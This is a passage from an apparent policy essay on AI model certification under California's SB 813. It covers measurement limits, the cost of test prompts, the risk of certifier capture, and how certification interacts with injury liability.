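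The most serious objection to these thresholds is that nobody yet knows how to measure many of the relevant behaviors well enough to justify closing a business, and the missing European standards support this. If a law fixed a poor measure now, providers would spend years optimizing for it. The objection is much stronger against automatic revocation than against a threshold that triggers only a retest or a repair. A certifier could also attach sanctions first to properties such as compliance with plainly harmful requests, which is much easier to grade than honesty.

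Cost is a weaker objection, at least for large certifiers. Weekly tests of 12 properties with 1,000 new prompts each use 624,000 prompts a year. If writing and checking a prompt costs 50 cents, that is $312,000. A certifier that sends the same prompts to 200 models would pay only about $1,560 per model, if the companies don't share the prompts with one another. Running the models and paying experts to review grave failures would add to this. A small certifier with five clients would have to charge each over $60,000 for the prompts alone.

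Capture is a more realistic danger. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, considered itself one of the few organizations qualified to become a certifier under the 2025 version. That version would also have let applicants audit their own independence and prevented the attorney general from modifying their plans. The final law lets verifiers charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result. But a company that dislikes a result can still hire a different verifier the next year.

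A certificate can also do harm if the law gives it too much weight. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have given a developer a defense against claims for injury or property damage if the model was certified when the injury occurred, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Decertification would have immediately removed that defense for later injuries. But a control chart with a built-in tolerance takes about six weeks to detect a rise to the 2% limit. People injured during those weeks could have lost their claims because the model was still certified, even though it no longer met the standard. The final law avoids this problem by making an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in court.
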